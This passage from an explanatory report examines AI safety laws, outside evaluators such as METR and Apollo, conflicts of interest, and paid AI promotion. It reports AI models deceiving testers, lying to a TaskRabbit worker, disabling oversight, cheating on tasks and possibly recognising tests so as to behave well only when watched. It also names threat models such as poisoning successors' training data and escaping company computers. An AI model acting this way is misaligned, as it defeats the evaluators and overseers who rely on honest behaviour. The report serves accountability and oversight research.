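Legislators have since tried to supply some of the missing conditions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The main duties in the two state laws apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice, finished in July 2025, to show that they comply with binding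 duties in the AI Act. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties under the Act from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Publish | A safety framework, reviewed yearly, and a report with each new frontier model | A safety framework and model reports, broadly as in California | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
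| Send to officials | Summaries of risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months | Incident reports and a statement of who owns the company | The full framework, and a full report on each model, normally before release |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None in the code itself; fines come from the Act |
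| Whistleblowers | Bans retaliation and requires an anonymous internal channel | No protection of its own beyond general state labour law | Signatories promise not to retaliate; EU whistleblower law also applies |

All three mainly require companies to say what they will do and then report on it, and none sets a level of risk that a model must stay below. California's law goes further by penalising a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Those two rules address unverifiable claims more directly than any scorecard can, because the state's attorney general, unlike a newspaper reader, can demand internal documents.

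Under California's law, the company still writes its own framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the law had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise about ASL-4, but it would have had to explain the change more openly. Anthropic now addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Readers therefore can't assume that Anthropic has broken the law if it breaks a promise in that policy.

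The penalties are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer subject to the main duties. The fine would probably hurt a company less than a state official's finding that it had misled the public about catastrophic risk.

Much of the new information will go to officials, not the public. In California, companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why. They report incidents confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. In Europe, the AI Office receives the full reports and the public may get only a summary. Under these laws, the public relies less on trust in developers and more on trust in agencies that have seen information it has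 not. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the European code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it must still comply with the Act by other means.

Some early evidence suggests that disclosure laws lead companies to write more detailed safety policies. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. Its reviewers complained that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions.

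California's whistleblower rule may matter more than its reporting rules, because it protects people who can compare the published text with what happens inside the company. It also partly closes the gap that the "Right to Warn" signers complained of, because it covers dangerous activities even if they break no law. An employee is protected if she reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk. She can report her concern to the attorney general or federal authorities, and the company may not use a contract to stop her. But the rule protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who found the same problem would have to rely on the state's older and narrower laws.

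## Outside evaluators and the limits of their independence, 2023 to 2026

Employees can compare a developer's promises with its conduct, but they may risk their jobs and shares by speaking out. Since 2023, developers have also let some outside evaluators test models, read unredacted reports and question staff, usually under agreements that limit what they can publish. The public can learn something from their approval only if the evaluators see enough to notice a serious problem and would report it.

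### From a test of GPT-4 to government institutes

In March 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 brought this kind of testing to a wide audience. OpenAI had given early versions of the model to ARC Evals, a small team at Paul Christiano's non-profit, the Alignment Research Center. The team tested whether GPT-4 could gather money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and resist attempts to shut it down. OpenAI reported that the model was ineffective at these tasks in preliminary experiments. It also disclosed that ARC had not tested the final version and could not train the model further for the tasks, so a better-equipped team might have got the model to do more.

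Newspapers mostly repeated one episode, in which GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit for help, and when the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC's researchers had guided parts of the exchange and used the TaskRabbit site on the model's behalf, so the story was better evidence that GPT-4 could produce a convincing lie than that it could act alone.

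The team left ARC in December 2023 and took the name METR, according to METR's *Updates*. Some people came to see it as a standing inspector that would raise the alarm if a laboratory did anything dangerous. METR publicly denied that it played this role. It had no official oversight role at the companies, and it had done its early work under confidentiality agreements and without the access needed for a proper evaluation.

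Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023 with philanthropic grants, specialises in studying scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not give it. In December 2024, Apollo reported that several leading models would sometimes disable oversight or lie about their actions in artificial scenarios designed to elicit this behaviour. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it deceived so readily. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem by the time of release. The episode reflects well on both organisations, because Apollo gave an unwelcome verdict and Anthropic published it.

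Governments set up their own evaluators at about the same time. Britain gave a taskforce £100 million in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced an institute of the same name, with far less money, inside its national standards agency. The two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. Taxpayers fund both, so neither depends on donors or developers for money. But developers gave them models voluntarily, and politicians can change their purpose. In 2025 both institutes dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other. The British one became the AI Security Institute and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

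### Three different jobs

Press reports tend to call all of this "testing", but evaluators do at least three different jobs, and METR has done each of them.

One way to evaluate a model is to test it directly, by setting it tasks and measuring the results. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes its work on OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI system read GPT-5's reasoning and caught the model cheating many times. This review also helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI answer an "assurance checklist" of assumptions behind the tests that only the company could confirm, so even this direct test relied partly on the developer's word.

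An evaluator can instead review the developer's own argument that a risk is low. The reviewer sees internal evidence and can find bad reasoning quickly, but starts from the questions and facts the developer selected. In its first published review of this kind, METR said it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on good faith and that the process would not withstand a developer who tried to game it.

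The most demanding of the three jobs is an independent assessment, in which the evaluator chooses the question, gathers evidence and reaches its own conclusion. It is the most likely to uncover a danger the developer never thought to ask about, but it also needs the most cooperation from the developer.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has submitted more of its published risk arguments to METR than any other developer, so it is the best-documented case. The first four rows of the table list reviews of Anthropic's arguments, and the last lists an independent assessment.

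| Published | Subject | What METR saw | Redactions | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, an internal review, sample test data, written answers, one staff interview | Small cuts to Anthropic's report, which METR thought reasonable | Agreed that the risk was low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages in Anthropic's report, one rewording in METR's review | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible |
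| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, an internal review, some monitoring results | None in METR's review | Agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August Risk Report | Anthropic's Risk Report | None in METR's review | Agreed that the risk was low |
| November 2026 | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | About 11 weeks of internal data, staff interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | Capabilities improving about twice as fast as a year earlier |

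In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues presented their argument as practice for obligations the company might later take on. They considered nine ways a model could contribute to a later catastrophe, such as poisoning its successors' training data or escaping from the company's computers. They argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

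The most useful result of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was a correction to Anthropic's account of how it trained its model. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other models can read it for signs of bad intentions. But if a developer penalises bad reasoning during training, the model may learn to act on it without writing it down. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on its model. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of its report. Anthropic had apparently misunderstood its own training process, and might have published the mistake if nobody had asked.

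Over two months of exchanges, METR cut its list of significant issues from six to three and its list of minor ones from 17 to nine. Its main remaining objection was that Opus 4 might conceal misaligned aims without reasoning about it in words. METR thought this unlikely because earlier models had shown no sign of it and Opus 4 was not very capable. METR also could not verify the estimates Anthropic shared of how much computing power had gone into each model. It had arranged to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, but had spoken to only one by the time of publication.

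In March 2026, METR reviewed a more capable model, Opus 4.6, and had more doubts. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR said that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests as tests, and that those tests had missed some known misbehaviour. METR (2026) found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, though it had searched for cheating somewhat differently. Anthropic told METR privately that an experiment on whether the model could carry out secret side tasks without attracting attention had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors.

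Anthropic revised its report within three weeks, and METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. The reviewers were still "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests, but they agreed with the overall conclusion. METR (2026) said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

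METR's strongest criticism, in May 2026, concerned the risk that AI could take over research and speed it up dangerously. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to show what Opus 4.6 couldn't do, so the company relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes faults in Anthropic's employee survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50%, so 16 such answers would be consistent with a risk of 1% or of 49%. Anthropic told employees at the top of the form that it would use their answers to decide whether the model met the threshold, and labelled the key table as covering abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 participants initially gave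 an answer higher than "unlikely", and two of those said that the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR had reason to distrust such surveys because, in a randomised trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research without completely replacing researchers.

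METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field since its release. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the missing answer, and prepared a second version of the review that dropped this complaint but kept the main criticism.

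METR said that the risk was very low, but also that Anthropic had not shown this. The second finding matters more for anyone deciding how far to trust the company's next safety claim, and someone who read only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would have missed it.

In both March and May, METR based some of its confidence on the model's record in public use. A reviewer working before a release would not have that evidence. That record is also weaker evidence of how a model behaves inside Anthropic, where it has access to the company's code and research.

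In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company attributed the rise to recent incidents during cybersecurity tests and said its arguments probably still supported "very low". thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but had not. METR reviewed the report's section on misalignment in October and agreed with the "low" rating.

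On 5 November METR published two more documents, a review of the August report's section on automated research and an assessment of its own. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the assessment drew on employee interviews and internal data from mid-August to late October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. It also reported that employees with access to the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure came from informal polls and interviews, so METR's objections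 to the survey in May also apply to it. The 1.9 estimate came from benchmark scores and does not depend on the productivity figure.

Outsiders can't check much of the evaluators' reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But it acknowledged that the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal.

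Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drove the acceleration would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The argument is reasonable, but it would equally suit a company that wanted to keep its methods from competitors. The redactions had covered small technical details in 2025, but a year later they covered most of the important evidence on a much more pressing question.

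METR's staff disagreed about parts of the evidence. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, went further than the assessment. thezvi quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish said that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own view of where it stood.

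METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion about risk in each of the first four cases in the table. This could mean that METR was lenient, or that it was careful and the risk really was low each time. The May review is better evidence of METR's standards, because a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic could easily have accepted the survey.

### Who can block or change a review

METR's agreement with Anthropic required it to submit its reviews to the company before publishing them. In 2025 METR understood this as a check for leaked secrets, and Anthropic changed nothing. In March and May 2026 Anthropic could also veto a review. It did not use this power, though METR reworded one minor point in March to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR said at the time that it wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future, but Anthropic could still veto the October review.

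A veto limits what readers can learn even if the company never uses it. Readers can see that Anthropic allowed a critical review in May, but they might not hear about one it had stopped. However, METR was allowed to say throughout that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if none appeared.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to internal models and confidential information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what non-public information about itself METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made small edits for accuracy or to add information.

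However, the companies could withdraw at any point before they approved the use of their information, and no one would be told. All four named companies stayed, but outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth joined and left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would find something damaging at 30% of companies and that half of those would withdraw. Of every 100 companies that started, 85 would remain, and 15 of those would have a damaging finding. Readers would therefore see a rate of about 18% instead of 30%, even though every published sentence was true.

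METR was unusually frank about the subtler pressures. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main findings, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions and said that future assessments should have clearer disclosure standards.

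Most of these choices are defensible individually, since any careful writer would drop a weak claim that didn't matter much. But the evaluator's relationship with the companies pushes all the choices in the same direction. The public would also like to know which of the four companies was the most careless, and METR tried not to invite that comparison. A reader commented below the post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which was probably true while evaluation was voluntary.

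### The FrontierMath dispute

The best-known failure to disclose a relationship involved FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced the benchmark in November 2024, when the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI said that its new model o3 had solved more than 25%. Epoch then disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions.

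Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems had not known about Epoch's partnership with OpenAI. In January 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, explained that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set for independent checks. A researcher at OpenAI said the company had not used the FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own evaluation.

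When OpenAI released o3 in April, Epoch measured its score on FrontierMath at about 10%. This doesn't show that the December score was false, because OpenAI had tested a different version in December and Epoch used a different selection of problems. No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the test. OpenAI's money may even have improved the benchmark, since good mathematicians are expensive. But for six weeks people judged FrontierMath without knowing who had paid for it, although the funding could have been disclosed in one sentence of the November announcement. Epoch's agreement not to disclose it gave readers a reason to suspect that there were other undisclosed terms.

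### Money, free access and friends

Donors fund METR, which does not accept payment from developers for its evaluations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. However, Scripps News reports that developers have given METR free access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models, and that METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR could buy plenty of tokens with that money, but it depends on developers for early access to unreleased models, which they can withdraw at any time.

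*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the company. The evidence of closeness comes from METR's own disclosures that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

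Evaluators and developers also have close professional ties. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, and the British institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Holden Karnofsky, who co-wrote Anthropic's pilot report, previously helped run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded ARC and Apollo.

Evaluators reply that very few people can do this work, and that most of them learned it at a developer or alongside people who did. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires expertise, including knowledge of how a model can mislead its testers, and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. These financial rules do not cover friendships, and no policy could easily stop people in a small field from knowing one another. METR relies mainly on disclosure,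 and now states whether a developer has redacted METR's work and whether the missing material affected its conclusions. Gyges praises METR's candour but does not accept that it is independent, and the two judgements are compatible.

Some of the terms have since improved. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that evaluators had worried about developers influencing them by limiting publication and controlling information. It also reports that METR's embedded staff can now publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Gyges's objection about authority still applies because the arrangement is voluntary, whereas auditors in other industries often have legal standing.

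These ties could make evaluators too alarmist as well as too lenient. People who give money to METR or Apollo generally think that AI may be very dangerous, and they have less reason to donate to an evaluator that keeps finding nothing. Colleagues may also push an evaluator toward alarm. Access to developers encourages tact, but this won't neatly cancel out the pressure from donors and colleagues. Access is most likely to affect what an evaluator says about a particular company, while donors and colleagues are most likely to affect what it says about AI in general.

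### What the tests cannot yet measure

Researchers at the British institute made the charge of alarmism themselves. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, from July 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers badly wanted the animals to talk, read too much into striking anecdotes and often had no proper controls. Summerfield and his colleagues found the same weaknesses in work on AI: reliance on a few memorable transcripts, vague hypotheses, missing comparison conditions, and the use of words such as "lie" and "want" before experiments had shown that they applied. They also warned of groupthink, because many of the papers came from a small, overlapping group who already expected dangerous AI soon. They did not claim that scheming was impossible or not worth studying.

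The TaskRabbit story fits their description well. Later experiments addressed part of the criticism. In September 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo and OpenAI measured how often models took covert actions across more than 180 test environments, before and after training meant to prevent it. For o3, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%. A before-and-after comparison on this scale is much better evidence than a single transcript. But the training also made the models more likely to say they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside testing.

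Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 scenarios and sees no misbehaviour. By a standard statistical rule, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. Now suppose the model recognised 900 of the scenarios as tests and would have behaved well in those regardless. Only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, so the limit rises to about 3%. If it recognised all 1,000, the evaluator has learned nothing about how it behaves when it believes the situation is real.

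Nobody knows how many scenarios a model recognised as tests. Researchers can count the runs in which it writes that it suspects a test, but it may also notice without writing so. In one study Anthropic chose its main examples from runs with no such remark, and conceded that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. METR recommended in March that Anthropic investigate how often its models recognise tests and how this affects their behaviour. Deeper access helps with this problem, since a developer can sometimes examine or alter a model's internal workings, but making the evaluator more independent would not.

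Measuring what a model can do is also difficult. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long a skilled person would need. The result depends on the tasks, the model's tools, and how the evaluator scores runs in which the model cheats. Suppose a model appears to complete 60 of 100 tasks of a given length but cheated on 15 of those 60. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 45% if it counts as failure, and 53% if the evaluator discards those runs. Tasks of that length are beyond the model's time horizon only if cheating counts as failure.

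This uncertainty was severe in METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR produced three incompatible figures for the model's time horizon and did not consider any of them robust.

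## Hired advisers, paid endorsers and celebrity critics, 2025 and 2026

Few people read evaluators' reports, but many more hear about AI companies from familiar figures in politics, sport or social media. Developers have been hiring and paying such people, though the most famous of them rarely make safety claims. An adviser such as a former prime minister lends a company standing, while an endorser such as a footballer or lifestyle influencer makes it more familiar. A staff communicator explains the company's technical work to people who couldn't otherwise follow it.

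### Former politicians

Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister from 2022 to 2024, became a paid part-time adviser to both Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. While in office, he hosted the 2023 AI Safety Summit and launched the government institute that now tests Anthropic's models. Former ministers had to seek advice on new jobs from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which published its replies.

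ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Sunak's job at Anthropic found no reason to think it was a reward for anything he had done in office. The committee worried more that he might give the company unfair access to government. For two years after leaving office, he could not lobby the British government for Anthropic, start contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for its contracts. He could advise only on strategy, economics and geopolitics. Sunak described the role as "akin to operating as an internal think tank" and said he would give the pay to a charity he and his wife had set up. The committee added that its advice was "not an endorsement of the appointment".

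The second letter, ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the Microsoft job, set nearly identical conditions. Sunak described the work in almost the same words, but added that he would speak at Microsoft's annual summit. According to the letter, Microsoft is the largest investor in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Sunak's association with both Microsoft and Anthropic is therefore little evidence that he prefers one company's safety practices to the other's.

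These conditions protect the government's secrets and contacts. They do not address the risk that the public might see the founder of the safety institute on Anthropic's payroll and infer that he has examined its models and thinks they are safe. The job he described does not involve examining them. The two-year restrictions ended in July 2026, although the separate ban on paid lobbying by members of Parliament has no time limit.

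Liam Booth-Smith, Sunak's former chief of staff, had already joined Anthropic's external affairs team in May 2025, according to ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025).

George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, has a more public job running OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI's programme for working with governments on national AI plans. Reuters reported his appointment in December 2025. By January he and Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, were pitching the programme to officials, according to RTÉ. The two-year rules did not apply to Osborne because he had left office more than nine years earlier.

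Unlike Sunak, Osborne vouched for his employer. In a statement quoted by UKTN (2025), he said it was clear that OpenAI's leaders "care very deeply about their mission" to develop AI responsibly. In Mayer and his colleagues' terms, this is a claim about benevolence, and it doesn't mention any model or test. He made it before he started work, when he presumably knew those leaders mostly from being recruited by them. Almost anyone taking a senior job would say something similar whether or not it was true, so his statement should barely change a listener's mind.

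Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister who ran global affairs at Meta until early 2025, went further when Meta released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download in July 2023. He told the BBC that warnings about human extinction concerned models that did not yet exist, and that current ones were in many ways "quite stupid". This was a real safety claim about a particular release and, as far as anyone has shown since, a fair description of Llama 2. But Clegg had no technical background and was passing on his colleagues' assessment, much as Hawking had passed on Russell's. The argument also stops working as models improve, and a listener who remembered only Clegg's reassurance might not notice.

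### Celebrities and influencers

Charles Porch, who spent 15 years at Instagram persuading famous people to use it, runs OpenAI's celebrity outreach. *New York Magazine* profiled him in 2026, *Futurism* wrote a scathing commentary on the subject, and the Greek news site iefimerida retold both. According to iefimerida, Lionel Messi starred in an OpenAI advertising campaign for the World Cup, and Porch arranged a dinner between Sam Altman and the actress Gwyneth Paltrow, which they first postponed after rumours caused an outcry. Porch calls himself a relationships person who brings everyone together around the new technology.

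OpenAI also pays much less famous people. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT* cites a *Business Insider* count of sponsored posts about ChatGPT, which rose from 61 in June 2026 to 141 in August. That month, OpenAI took a group of creators to a summer-camp-themed retreat in New York's Hudson Valley to try a new work tool. Straight Arrow News' *OpenAI influencer retreat sparks debate over AI, sponsorships and ‘selling out’* reports that many of their followers accused them of selling out or of ignoring AI's environmental impact. One creator deleted her post. OpenAI replied that it welcomed healthy debate and valued creators who chose to engage with it.

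OpenAI's competitors also pay creators to promote AI. Mint's *Tech giants offer up to $600,000 to promote AI*, citing CNBC, reports that Microsoft and Google have paid individual creators between $400,000 and $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months, and that Anthropic and Meta hire creators too. Some creators refuse, including Jack Lepiarz, a performer with more than seven million followers, who turns down every AI promotion because he thinks the technology will make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living. His refusal costs him money, which is good evidence that he means it, but his objection concerns jobs and is not evidence about whether any model is dangerous.

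The paid posts don't discuss that either. They show people using ChatGPT at work or at home, and viewers can check whether it is any good by trying it. But the posts may still affect beliefs about safety. In a 2000 study, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave students information about technologies such as nuclear power and food preservatives. Students who read that a technology had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although the text didn't mention risk. The researchers' explanation was that people base both judgements on a general feeling about the technology. A pleasant video about meal planning could therefore make AI seem safer without making a safety claim that critics could dispute.

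### The Build American AI campaign

Political groups have paid influencers for a different purpose. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. According to Fortune (2025), it started with $100 million and backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, to support politicians friendly to AI and oppose others. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that in October 2025 the super PAC created a non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, to advertise for federal regulation of AI instead of state laws. The non-profit does not have to name its donors. Its organisers promised to highlight the opportunities AI creates and to challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

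*WIRED* revealed in 2026 that Build American AI was paying influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises *WIRED*'s account of the campaign. At first, lifestyle creators praised American AI in posts about family routines and productivity. Later, marketing agencies offered creators money to warn about China, with scripts they could deliver while cooking or looking after children. *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, published by the Russian outlet The Insider, gives the reported price as $5,000 for a TikTok video. In one suggested script, the speaker has just learned that China might overtake the United States in AI and worries that it could then get hold of her children's data.

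On 1 April an influencer with 1.4 million followers posted a call for investment in American technology. *WIRED* found that the post was marked as an advertisement but did not name the advertiser. By the time The Insider checked the post, someone had added a line saying that the influencer was proud to work with Build American AI. That is an improvement, but it came too late for most of the people who had seen the post, and they still can't tell from the name who provided the money.

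OpenAI told *WIRED* that it had no corporate ties to Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them no funding or other support. Palantir, whose executives Leading the Future also names as supporters, denied funding them as well. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that OpenAI's president, Brockman, and his wife are among the few donors behind at least $50 million of the super PAC's money, and that the super PAC had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. These records are consistent with OpenAI's statement, since Brockman can spend his own fortune, but a reader told only that "OpenAI is not involved" would miss the important fact that its president helped fund the super PAC. Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, says that OpenAI has recently distanced itself from the super PAC.

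By August 2026, Build American AI had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign to promote data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). The $500,000 from Leading the Future is 1% of that sum, so the public doesn't know where most of the money came from.

Build American AI has also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer found that it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000, or a little over a dollar per name, on advertisements asking people to leave their contact details and help America "beat China". People who signed the AI risk letters, by contrast, had a specific statement to accept or reject.

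A later investigation covers more people but has weaker evidence. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from November 2026, traced shortened links on X to the influencer marketing firm Urban Legend and concluded that more than 80 influencers had "likely" been paid to share articles about AI, mostly without saying so. The Midas Project, which campaigns against the big AI companies, publishes Model Republic. Urban Legend declined to comment. Because the firm pays by the click, the links are good evidence that the posts earned money, but they are poor evidence of who the clients were. Only one post named Build American AI. Many of the articles attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", so these campaigns can't all have served the same developers. Three of the articles were cautious about AI.

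Almost none of this material contains a safety claim in the strict sense. Its argument is that slowing down is dangerous because China would win. This is an argument for accepting risk, with no indication of how large the risk is.

Opponents use the same methods, so viewers have as much reason to ask who paid for a video that warns about AI as for one that promotes it. Transformer points out that Anthropic is the only disclosed donor to Public First Action, a rival political group that presents itself as fighting "Big Tech". The Future of Life Institute funds online creators to make content about AI and its dangers.

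### Staff who explain safety work

Developers employ some people specifically to communicate safety claims. In the month after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Marketing Brew described several OpenAI job listings for people to explain the company's safety work to the public. One listing, which OpenAI has since taken down, was for a "strategic narrative and impact lead" who would join the team that investigates misuse and produce "evidence-backed safety impact retrospectives". Another was for someone to translate technical safety work "without sacrificing precision" and help outsiders understand "the uncertainties that remain".

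That is a good description of what the public needs. A system card can run to hundreds of pages, and someone who knows the field and writes plainly helps others find the weak points. But the communicator's job, according to the listing, also includes finding "the narrative thread" and deciding which details matter, so someone who works for the company chooses which details the public sees. Outsiders could judge such a team by whether it ever publishes a retrospective on a safeguard that failed.

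Other companies' listings are closer to sales. Anthropic advertised for someone to tell business customers about the "transformative potential of safe AI", a phrase that implies the safety of its AI is settled. Cohere, a Canadian developer, wanted a manager to prepare messages on sensitive policy questions such as security and copyright. None of the three companies commented to Marketing Brew. Digiday's *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight* had reported the same trend in January, when Microsoft's AI division and Nvidia hired new marketing chiefs, and attributed the hiring to the industry's "image problem".

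### The superintelligence statement

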